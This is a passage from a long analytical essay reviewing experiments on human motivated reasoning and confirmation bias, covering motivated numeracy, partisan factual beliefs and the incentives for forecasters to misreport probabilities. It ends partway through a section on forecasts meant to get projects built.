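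The applicants first read about six real trials of programmes that fitted lessons to pupils' level. All six had raised test scores, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. More than 87 per cent of applicants predicted an effect in that range for a new trial. They then received invented data from the new trial and estimated its effect in one state and then in another. The files used 99 to mark a missing test score. This was documented, but an applicant who overlooked it would treat 99 as a real score. The mistake made the programme appear to raise scores by about 0.15 standard deviations in one state and to lower them by 0.16 in the other. When 99 was treated as missing, the estimated effect was about zero in both.

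Ferman and Finamor randomly assigned which state came first, and so whether the mistake first gave an expected or a surprising result. Their main analysis used 788 applicants who had shown they could run the required regression. In the first state, 7.8 per cent of applicants spotted the mistake when it gave the expected result, and 8.8 per cent when it gave the surprising one. They had planned this comparison in advance, and a gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.61).

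After seeing the data, they also compared how many applicants noticed the mistake only when they reached the second state. About 0.5 per cent noticed it then if the second result was expected, and about 2 per cent if it was surprising (p = 0.06). Combining both comparisons gives a difference of 1.4 percentage points (p = 0.05), an increase of 18 per cent on a base of 7.8 per cent. The paper describes this as "almost 20%".

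The relative figure makes the effect sound bigger than it was. About nine in ten applicants missed the mistake, whether it produced the expected result or a surprising one. If random errors went through checking like this, about 504 of every 1,000 that survived would favour the expected result. Applicants with better coding scores spotted the mistake more often, but there was no sign that a surprising result affected their checking any less.

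Seth Herd (2026) argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that measured effects tend to understate confirmation bias, because it acts at several stages of thinking and compounds. Small biases do compound, as the consultant's did, but the ones in the experiment are very small. If an analysis began with twenty such errors, those left after checking would favour the expected result by about a seventh of one error on average, while chance alone would typically leave an imbalance of about four errors. An analyst about to publish a surprising number may check it far more thoroughly than a job applicant would, which would make the bias larger, but the experiment did not measure this.

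The study also tested the effect of expectation rather than desire. The applicants had no stake in an invented teaching programme, and wanting a job gave them all a reason to find the right answer, whatever it was. Ferman and Finamor conjecture that people may also be less careful when checking results they like.

### Seventy-one teams with the same data

An analyst whose code has no bugs can still try different formulas and stop when one gives an answer she likes. If each reasonable formula has an independent one-in-five chance of giving such an answer, she has a 67 per cent chance of getting one within five attempts.

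Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for a pattern like this in an earlier experiment by Breznau and two colleagues. In that experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Every team first reproduced a study that had found no effect, then extended it however it thought best. Together, the teams produced 1,253 models.

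Each model estimated how much support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the pro-immigration teams found that support rose by 1.4 percentage points, and the anti-immigration teams found that it fell by 1.9. The gap is small compared with the spread of the estimates. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, size and experience, the gap grew to 8.5 points, or 0.085 on the paper's scale (p = 0.008). Most of the increase came from adjusting for discipline.

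Five choices accounted for about two thirds of the adjusted gap. One was whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving each year. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that tended to give the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones. Other participants rated descriptions of the models without seeing the results and gave the moderate teams the highest scores.

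The original paper on the experiment concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results, but it compared teams after adjusting for the kinds of model they used. Borjas and Breznau argue that ideology influences the results through the choice of model, so adjusting for that choice hides ideology's effect.

One suggested explanation is fairly innocent. Research takes time, so people may stop looking once they have an appealing result. But the data do not show which models the teams tried and discarded, so nobody can tell whether this happened. The gap remained after adjusting for how strongly the researchers had believed the hypothesis beforehand. This is some evidence that the gap came from what they wanted to find rather than what they expected to find, though a questionnaire cannot cleanly separate the two.

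Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. They mainly object to the adjustment for discipline, which in effect compares teams only within the same disciplinary category. A team alone in its category therefore contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. This excluded four teams and 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. Auspurg and Brüderl call this a coding error, and when they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect also disappeared when they measured the outcome and weighted the models as the original paper had.

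*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that supports the critics, quotes their further objection that an adjustment needs a good justification when a link is close to zero before it and significant after it. Borjas and Breznau had given a reason to adjust for a researcher's discipline, which may affect both political views and methods. According to the critics, the two researchers had not explained why differences between disciplines should have hidden the effect of ideology.

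In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau replied that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that the critics had offered no new evidence that would change their conclusions. They noted that their paper had already acknowledged the small sample. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as an error. An adjustment of this kind always ignores a team that is alone in its category, so someone could think the categories badly drawn without calling them an error.

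Both sides ran many models to show that their answer was robust. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 and found a significant effect in 88 per cent of them, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 and found a significant effect in only three, which were the original paper's preferred model and two close variants. Each side chose which models to include, so these proportions depend on those choices as well as on the data. A non-significant result also does not show that ideology had no effect. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, and a comparison with so few could easily miss a real gap or find a false one.

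It is unclear which answer the researchers would have wanted. A reader of the blog post had libertarian friends who favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for social programmes. A gap could also come from some other difference between researchers who favour immigration and those who oppose it, since nobody assigned the teams their views at random. Experiments that randomly assign people a side avoid this problem.

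## Whether wanting an answer changes the number, and whether numerical skill protects

Random assignment can put people on a side without changing what they already believe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave students the file of a real Texas lawsuit for $100,000 by an injured motorcyclist against a car driver. Each student played one of the two parties, chosen at random, and bargained over a settlement with a student playing the other. Before bargaining, everyone privately predicted what a judge who had read the same file would award. A prediction within $5,000 of the judge's figure earned a dollar.

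When students knew their role before they read the file, those playing the motorcyclist predicted that the judge would award about $18,500 more, on average, than those playing the driver did. Two people whose predictions are that far apart can't both earn the $1 bonus for accuracy. The students had another reason to be accurate, since the judge's award applied if they failed to settle. The bonus did not eliminate the gap, but every student was offered it, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would have been wider without it.

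Other students learned their role only after reading the file. The two sides' predictions then differed by about $7,000, and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28 per cent of pairs who knew their roles from the start. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen during reading, which fits Kunda's account of how desire influences the search for evidence.

Professionals' scores can also shift towards the side that hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) hired more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and the others for the defence. Experts on the prosecution's side tended to give higher scores. On a psychopathy checklist, which requires considerable judgement, the gap reached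 0.85 standard deviations, enough to put the average prosecution expert above about 80 per cent of the defence experts. The gap was smaller on a second scale, which mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions. The researchers paid the experts for their time, not their accuracy, so the study does not show whether rewarding accuracy would have changed the results.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied debaters at international competitions, where organisers decide at random who argues for a motion and who argues against it. Debaters stated their beliefs about facts relevant to the motion and earned money for accuracy. Their beliefs leaned towards the side they had to defend, and so did their confidence in its case. The effect was smaller than in earlier laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and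 when the researchers increased the reward tenfold.

These experiments are good evidence that being on one side can change a person's estimate, but it is harder to tell how much of the change comes from wanting a particular answer. A debater preparing a speech has to look for arguments on one side, and she may come to believe them because they are the ones she has in mind. The forensic experts may have wanted to please a client, or they may have read the file while thinking about the client's question.

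### Taking prior belief out of the comparison

People aren't randomly assigned their politics, so a Democrat and a Republican may read the same news differently just because they already believe different things. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to cancel out those beliefs. In one question, he told participants that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Thaler assumed that Republicans would want the answer to be high and Democrats would want it to be low. Participants had to give a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

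Suppose a participant guesses 60. A message then tells her either that the answer is greater than 60 or that it is less. The message comes at random from either "True News", which is always correct, or "Fake News", which is always wrong. She does not know which source sent it, and has to state the probability that it was True News.

The message should not affect her answer. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the true rate is above 60, so True News would send "greater than" half the time. Fake News would send it whenever the true rate is below 60, which is also half the time, so the likelihood ratio is one. Her belief that crime rose under Obama, however strong, doesn't change this, because it is already reflected in her guess. Someone who thinks that crime soared will guess 80 instead, and will think the true rate is equally likely to be above or below 80.

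Thaler analysed nearly 8,000 such judgments on nine political topics from about 900 Americans who preferred one party. On average, they rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was wider among strong partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same result.

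Nine points is a moderate gap. A reader would produce roughly this gap by giving a welcome message a likelihood ratio of 1.2 when the correct ratio is one, and making the opposite mistake with an unwelcome message. Over several messages, mistakes of this size would compound, as they did with the five worthless signs that a charity's programme worked.

Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points. This can happen because, when a wish has already pushed someone's guess too high, the correct message is that the answer is lower, while the false message is that it is even higher, which is closer to what she wants to believe. On the neutral questions, where nobody had much reason to prefer an answer, participants did not trust Fake News more.

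Thaler paid for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, which gave people a better chance of a $10 bonus if they stated their true credence. The gap appeared anyway, but the rule penalises small departures very little. Someone whose true credence is 50 per cent and who says 55 loses, on average, a quarter of a point out of 100. Everyone faced the same rule, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without it.

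The participants may only have been cheering for their party, but their second guesses count against this. Half of them guessed again after seeing the message, and they were more likely to follow it when it suited their party. Someone who only wanted to cheer could have done so in the first guess and would have had no reason to move further. Alternatively, people may have guessed hastily at first, then moved towards their party's view when a second screen made them think again. Thaler found that they spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

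People also differ in what they want to believe. In *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler reports on participants who guessed how many of 100 others they had outscored and then judged a message about that guess. Men trusted flattering messages more than unflattering ones, while women trusted both equally. Men had also overestimated their rank by about 6 places, and women had not overestimated theirs. On the political questions, however, men and women were about equally biased. So a person who judges one subject evenly may still be biased on another where she cares about the answer.

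After Thaler controlled for party preference, the bias was about the same among people with more and less education, differing by at most three percentage points. But education is only a rough proxy for the ability to reason with numbers, which other researchers have tested directly.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. They then showed each person the results of an invented study. In one version, doctors had tested a new cream for skin rashes, and participants had to say whether people who used it were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not. Participants saw the four counts below, without the percentages.

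| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The correct method is to compare the share of people who got better in each group, and those who used the cream were less likely to get better than those who did not. The researchers chose the counts so that two tempting shortcuts would wrongly suggest that the cream works. One is to note that more cream users got better (223) than got worse (75), but some rashes clear up on their own. The other is to note that more of the people who got better had used the cream (223) than had not (107), but far more people used the cream than went without it.

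A second group saw the same counts with the two column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. Two more groups saw the same counts presented as results from a study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Their column headings were "decrease in crime" and "increase in crime", and the order differed between the two groups. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

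Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the problem wrong. Numeracy helped on the skin-cream version, where about three quarters of the top tenth on the numeracy test answered correctly and politics made no difference. Only 57 per cent of the top tenth answered the gun-ban version correctly.

Participants' answers about the gun ban depended on whether the correct reading of the data suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare partisans who answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly with those who answered seven correctly. Among the less numerate, those whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those on the other side. Among the more numerate, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between the gaps has a margin of error of 16 points.

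Kahan and colleagues think that people calculate only when they have a reason to. If a quick look at the data suggests that gun bans cut crime, a liberal will accept that answer whether or not she is good with numbers. If it suggests that bans increase crime, she has a reason to check it, and she is more likely to find the mistake if she is numerate.

*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) objects that this account involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. The liberal who checks the table does the sum correctly, and the one who accepts the shortcut hardly reasons at all. This affects what a remedy would look like, because the error comes from skipping the arithmetic rather than distorting it.

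The more numerate partisans were more polarised but no less accurate. In Kahan's model, they were 21 to 32 percentage points more likely than the less numerate to read the table correctly when the data supported their side. When the data went against their side, they were 3 to 11 points more likely to read it correctly, although that difference could be due to chance.

Numerical skill may still have made partisans' errors more one-sided. Suppose that less numerate partisans correctly read 50 per cent of tables with welcome results and 25 per cent of those with unwelcome results, while numerate partisans manage 75 and 30 per cent. These figures are invented, but the gaps between welcome and unwelcome tables match those Kahan found. Over 100 tables of each kind, the less numerate make 125 errors, 60 per cent of which favour their own side. The numerate make 95, but 74 per cent favour their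 own side. An average of many answers from numerate partisans on the same side would therefore include fewer errors, but they would cancel out less.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and found the same pattern, as did an Australian study of climate change (both mentioned in Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*). Most later teams have found that politics affects how people read the table, but have not found that numeracy widens the gap.

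Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but no larger bias among more numerate people. This early failure to replicate the effect had only 55 participants, too few to give much evidence about whether bias is larger in one group than another. Cultural Cognition's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's site, used their paper to discuss how to tell whether a replication is convincing.

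In their paper, when participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the numerate were also more likely than the less numerate to choose the correct one even though it contradicted their beliefs. The numerate seem to have been biased when coming up with an interpretation, but not when judging the ones they were given. This result is worth testing in a large sample.

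Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) tested about 3,000 people, a large enough sample, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. They did not find that numeracy generally widened the political gap. Later reviewers disagree about whether to call this a failed replication or a mixed result.

Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, mostly British, and replaced the gun ban with a stricter immigration policy that was supposed to reduce radicalisation. People's politics affected how well they read the policy table (p = 0.03 on one measure of politics and 0.04 on another), but there was no sign that numeracy strengthened the effect (p = 0.72 and 0.87). Connor and colleagues still write that they "reproduce the motivated numeracy effect", but they mean only the political bias. Someone counting replications from abstracts could easily mistake this study for a successful one.

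Their study had its own problems. They ran out of money before reaching the 1,600 participants they had planned for. Everyone spent ten minutes researching medicine or immigration online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they read it. The average participant answered more than five of the seven numeracy questions correctly, so the test did little to distinguish people with good numerical skills from those with very good ones.

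Kahan had argued that failures like these might come from small or unrepresentative samples. To address this, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the American population. They checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

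People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, by almost the same amount whether or not the result suited them (p = 0.94 for the difference). On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the political gap was smaller among more numerate people. It was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Only the tax question had a larger gap among more numerate people, as Kahan would have predicted, and that could also be chance.

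I give this study more weight than the original on the question of skill because it had twice as many participants and covered five topics instead of one. It does not show that numeracy protects people either, since the 9-point gap was about as wide among numerate participants as among the rest.

The political gap does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any topic.

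### Paying people to read the table correctly

Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, tested 3,050 Americans with a table showing whether COVID-19 cases had risen or fallen in cities that required masks. They told two thirds of the participants, before showing them the table, that they would receive a dollar for the right answer.

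Payment did not make people more accurate. The paid and unpaid groups differed by less than a percentage point, with a margin of error of about four points. It is less clear whether payment reduced the bias. The table below gives the share of people who would answer correctly, according to the researchers' model. "Less numerate" means about one right answer out of six on the numeracy test, and "more numerate" means a little over four.

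| Group | Unwelcome result | Welcome result | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate, unpaid | 41% | 45% | 4 |
| More numerate, unpaid | 34% | 49% | 15 |
| Less numerate, paid | 40% | 39% | −1 |
| More numerate, paid | 40% | 49% | 9 |

The gap shrank by five or six points in both groups when money was at stake, but the researchers could not tell whether it shrank more for the numerate, as they had predicted. Stagnaro and colleagues list this experiment among the failures to replicate Kahan, which is fair because the main planned tests found no clear effect of numeracy on the bias. But the gap was wider among the numerate, in line with Kahan's result, by about 12 points without payment (p = 0.07) and 10 points with it (p = 0.02).

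Two further results make the study hard to interpret. The political bias appeared only among people who saw the table before they took the numeracy test. Payment also seemed to reduce the bias greatly among conservatives and to increase it among the more numerate liberals, but Chung and colleagues had not planned to split the participants by politics, and patterns found in unplanned splits often disappear in new samples.

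Chung and colleagues note that payment shrank the gap between parties in earlier experiments, where people reported facts or interpreted written passages. Reading the table may be different, because someone who is withholding an inconvenient fact may admit it for a dollar, but the payment won't enable her to compare 223 out of 298 with 107 out of 128. Most estimates in communities that reason with probabilities are more like reading the table than reporting a fact, since the estimator isn't withholding an answer she already knows.

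### Whether it is desire or prior belief

Kahan's pattern could also come from confirmation bias without motivated reasoning, with nobody wanting a particular answer. A liberal may believe that gun bans reduce crime because of what she has read. If a table seems at first glance to show the opposite, she may reasonably suspect that she has misread it and look again. If she is numerate, she is more likely to find a mistake when there is one. If the table seems to agree with what she believes, she moves on. A numerate conservative with the opposite beliefs would do the same, and the two would end up further apart than a liberal and a conservative who can't do the sum.

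Stagnaro and colleagues credit a version of this explanation to a 2021 paper by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, who suggested that people who score well on reasoning tests may defer more to their prior beliefs, rather than to their political identity. Kahan's experiment can't separate the two because he recorded people's politics but not what they thought gun bans did. One of his results suggests that expectations mattered. Whatever their politics, participants were about 26 points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that a ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people on both sides expected a ban not to work.

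Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, asked 1,000 Americans what they expected of a gun ban or a new skin cream before showing them a table. Political identity only weakly predicted those expectations, with a correlation of 0.24 for the gun ban. Numeracy did not clearly widen the gap between groups when participants were compared by politics, as in Kahan's work, but it did when they were compared by what they had expected. Numeracy also widened the gap between people with different expectations of the skin cream. More than half the participants had thought a new cream would probably make rashes worse, an expectation with no obvious link to political loyalty.

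This seemingly strong support for the prior-belief explanation has two weaknesses. Yu and Opfer had not planned the comparison. And on the skin cream, participants showed the opposite of ordinary confirmation bias, answering correctly 61 per cent of the time when the table contradicted their expectations and only 37 per cent when it agreed with them. Numeracy changed how expectations affected people's answers, but something other than a simple preference for familiar conclusions must also have affected them.

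Stagnaro and colleagues also measured people's prior beliefs. People were 6 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it agreed with those beliefs. After allowing for this, they were still 8 points more likely to read it correctly when it suited their politics. Numeracy did not strengthen either effect, so in this sample there was no extra bias among the numerate for prior beliefs to explain.

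Thaler's design separates belief from desire better than a questionnaire can, because a participant's own guess already reflects her beliefs, wherever they came from. Together, his results and Stagnaro's make it likely that wanting an answer has an effect separate from belief, probably a modest one. The evidence that numerical skill increases this effect is much weaker.

### Communities of numerate people

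Effective altruists and forecasters are probably far more numerate than the people in these experiments. One question on the numeracy tests, for example, is how many people out of 1,000 would get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10 per cent. Kahan's participants answered fewer than four of nine such questions correctly on average, whereas most regular users of a forecasting platform would presumably get nearly all of them right. Since the experiments compare people who can answer these questions with people who can't, we can learn little from them about whether the best forecaster in a group is less biased than the average one.

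The tables also differ from most of the estimates these communities argue about, because each table has one correct reading, which anyone can find by dividing the right numbers. Numerate people make fewer mistakes in reading such tables, even on political subjects. But no calculation can establish whether a stage has an 80 or a 95 per cent chance, or how much a charity's programme will raise incomes in twenty years. Numerical skill lets people combine their inputs correctly, but it helps them less in choosing those inputs, which is where wanting a particular answer can most affect the estimate.

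The form of the task seems to matter at least as much as the person's ability. Murrie's experts differed less on the scale that required less judgement. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, while printing the percentages beside the counts reduced it substantially. Printing the answer may help people who are reading a table, but it can't help people estimate the chance that cryonics will work, because nobody knows the correct probability.

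A community can't assume that its members' ability protects their estimates from what they want to be true. The experts and debaters were skilled, but the sides they were given still moved their judgements. In Ferman and Finamor's experiment on expected results, the better coders caught more errors but showed no sign of checking expected and unexpected results more evenly. The evidence also doesn't establish that clever people are better at fooling themselves. That claim rests largely on Kahan's experiment and a few successful replications, and the largest test on a representative sample didn't find the effect.

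## When a stated probability is a signal to others

The debaters Schwardmann studied became more confident in the positions they had to argue. A debater could also keep her old credence and state a different probability. People may do this to look competent, to show loyalty to a group or to get an audience to act. Someone who has fooled herself needs to reason better, but someone who misstates her credence already has a better estimate and needs an incentive to report it. Listeners can't easily tell these two people apart.

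### Forecasting to win

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.21. If she says 100 per cent, she scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, so she can expect a worse score of 0.30. But exaggerating can help her if she is competing with nine other forecasters who also believe 70 per cent, and the best score wins a prize, with ties broken by a draw. Each has a 10 per cent chance of the prize if all ten are honest, but her chance rises to 70 per cent if she alone says 100 per cent.

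The others can work this out too. Once they all say 100 per cent, she does better with a lower number, because she then wins outright in the 30 per cent of cases where the event doesn't happen. If she also said 100 per cent, all ten would tie whatever happened, and her chance of winning would be back to 10 per cent. So ten people with the same belief may publish quite different probabilities.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100 per cent. They point out that this can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A researcher who checked their public forecasts against events might mistake an attempt to win for a bias in their thinking.

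Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that organisers rarely pay each forecaster according to her score and usually reward only those at the top. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics, named its best 2 per cent "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

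Exaggeration helps a forecaster less in a contest with many questions, because she is unlikely to get lucky on all of them. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. She finished in the top three 13.5 per cent of the time when she was honest, 16.2 per cent when she distorted one forecast in the best way, and 17.3 per cent when she distorted two. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped her much less. In a comment on Sempere's 2020 post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, someone from the forecasting platform Metaculus suggested that more than 20 questions would probably be enough to make extreme forecasts pointless.

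However, a large number of questions doesn't guarantee honesty. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a forecaster who is far ahead of her rivals can gain by making her forecasts less extreme. Suppose each event has an expected outcome with a probability of 90 per cent. She knows which outcome that is, while her rival knows nothing and always says 50 per cent. If she reports 90 per cent each time, she wins when more than 70 per cent of the events go the expected way. If she reports 70 per cent, she wins when more than 60 per cent do. She gives up some of her expected lead so that a run of unexpected outcomes is less likely to make her lose.

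Over ten questions, this raises her chance of winning from about 96 to about 99 per cent. The advantage never quite disappears as questions are added, but with 32 questions it is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a real forecaster might not bother with it. Monroe and colleagues also found that two rivals stay nearly honest when both think they could win and both are unsure enough about the events and each other's forecasts.

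### What the platforms reward

Even without a prize, scoring rules can reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen described a flaw in the scoring of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and several related platforms. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign within a year, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he resigns within two weeks and no chance after that. If he resigns, the question closes and her score depends only on her forecast for those two weeks. If he stays, the question runs for 52 weeks and that forecast counts for only two of them. So her best expected score comes from stating 74 per cent at the start.

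Forecasts on whether the prime minister of Thailand would leave office started too high, as the scoring rule encouraged. This is only one question, and the forecasters may have made an honest mistake. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone consciously exploited the rule. A forecaster who happens to start high on such questions gets better scores, and may keep doing so without working out why.

Some forecasters knowingly skew their stated probabilities to improve their scores. One highly ranked forecaster, commenting on a question about whether the US government would sue a big technology company by January 2025, said he expected to earn a lot of points if it did. If it didn't, the question would close years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score any more.

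A forecaster can also improve her average score by choosing which questions to answer. If her average Brier score is 0.10, she can expect to make it worse by answering a question on which the right probability is 70 per cent, since even a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21. And if a platform scores people against each other, she can do better by copying the community's average forecast than by leaving a question blank. Copying makes the community's average slower to respond to news, because people who copy it often don't come back to update their forecasts.

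Competition also gives people a reason to withhold what they know. A member of Metaculus's top ten told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share." The ten highest-ranked users commented on between 0.7 and 60 per cent of the questions they forecast, and half of them on 6 per cent or fewer. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that these users would comment more if they didn't lose their advantage by doing so. That is plausible, but writing comments also takes time, and there is no comparison with similar forecasters who had nothing to lose by sharing. But forecasters have a reason to share too, since other users often point out the flaws in an unconvincing argument.

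Competition can make people gather either more or less evidence. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024), people predicted whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. They could turn cards over first, but this left them fewer resources for later predictions. When people could see how their rivals were playing and scoring, those paid by rank gathered less evidence than those paid for their own results. When they couldn't, those paid by rank tended to gather more.

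### Looking well informed

Professional economic forecasters also have a reputation to protect, which can pull their forecasts towards the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explained how in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent, and a forecaster's own research points to 4. She knows her research is imperfect, so she gives it the same weight as the common view and honestly expects 3 per cent.

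If her clients believe she is honest, they can work backwards from her forecast of 3 to her research result of 4. She expects growth of 3, so she expects that result to look a point too high. If she forecasts 2.5 instead, they will infer a research result of 3, and she will probably look better informed than she is.

Clients who understand this will stop taking her forecasts at face value. In the model, she can then convincingly tell them only whether her findings point up or down, not exactly what they are, so her wish to look like a good forecaster makes her forecasts less useful.

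Contests, by contrast, push forecasters away from the consensus. A forecaster who repeats the consensus and is right shares the credit with everyone else, so she gains by giving extra weight to what only she knows. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, modeled this motive together with the motive to stay close to the consensus and found that forecasters are honest only if the two balance exactly.

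Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low, as their contest theory predicts. But forecasters who sincerely overrated their own research would produce the same pattern. The wider evidence on financial analysts is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues describe two studies in which analysts strayed too far from the consensus and another whose results suggest that they stay too close. Less experienced analysts seem to stay closer, which fits the reputation theory, since they have yet to establish their reputations.

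A laboratory test avoids some of these problems because the experimenters know what each person has seen. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani studied people who wanted evaluators to think they were well informed. Participants reported what they knew more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand. The theory predicts this because people gain less by moving towards a weak consensus.

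### Answers that favour one's party

Chung's participants did not read a table any better when they were paid, but payment does change people's answers to some factual questions. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, surveyed more than 2,000 Americans in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. They asked for figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. An error about unemployment favored the respondent's party if a Republican underestimated the rate or a Democrat overestimated it.

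Without payment, 39.6 per cent of partisans' answers were flattering errors and 28.1 per cent were unflattering ones, a gap of 11.5 points. When people earned one or two dollars for each correct answer, the gap fell to 6.1 points. Prior and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those of the two payment experiments in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015).

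One explanation is that partisans know the inconvenient answer but don't give it unless someone pays them for it. Another is that they don't know the answer and guess that things are going badly because the other party is in charge. In that case, payment would make them think harder about the guess.

The 2008 survey offers some evidence on this because it gave a third group no money, only a message that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important.

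| Group in 2008 | Flattering errors | Correct answers | Unflattering errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or appeal | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% |

The appeal reduced the bias about as much as payment did, but it hardly changed the share of correct answers. It mostly replaced flattering errors with unflattering ones. If people had known the right answers and withheld them, an appeal that worked should have produced more correct answers. It looks more as if they were guessing, and guessed in a less partisan way when asked to be careful. People spent a median of 22 seconds on the screen with the appeal and 30 with payment, compared with 9 for the others, although they may have spent some of the extra time reading longer instructions.

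Other results better fit the idea that people withhold what they know. In 2004, payment raised the share of correct answers from 31.5 to 37.2 per cent. Without an incentive, people who knew more about politics gave more biased answers than those who knew less. Incentives removed this gap but had no effect on people who knew little. The better informed had more facts to withhold, but they were also better able to work out an answer when they tried, so even this result doesn't settle whether they were withholding knowledge.

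Paying people for correct answers could also lead them to give answers they don't believe. Someone who distrusts official statistics may give the official figure because she expects the researchers to pay for it.

Some of the partisan gap therefore reflects how people talk rather than what they believe, but probably not all of it. Thaler's participants favoured their party's version of the facts even when they were paid for accuracy, and about half of the gap in Prior's surveys remained despite incentives. The bias also appeared without an audience of fellow partisans, since people were answering researchers through a screen. Prior and colleagues found that mentioning President Bush in the questions seemed to increase the bias and halve the effect of the incentives, although the halving could easily be due to chance.

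### Numbers meant to get something built

In Marinovic and colleagues' model, reputation and competition make individual forecasters report something different from what they believe, but their forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average. By contrast, someone who wants an audience to act has a reason to err in the same direction every time.

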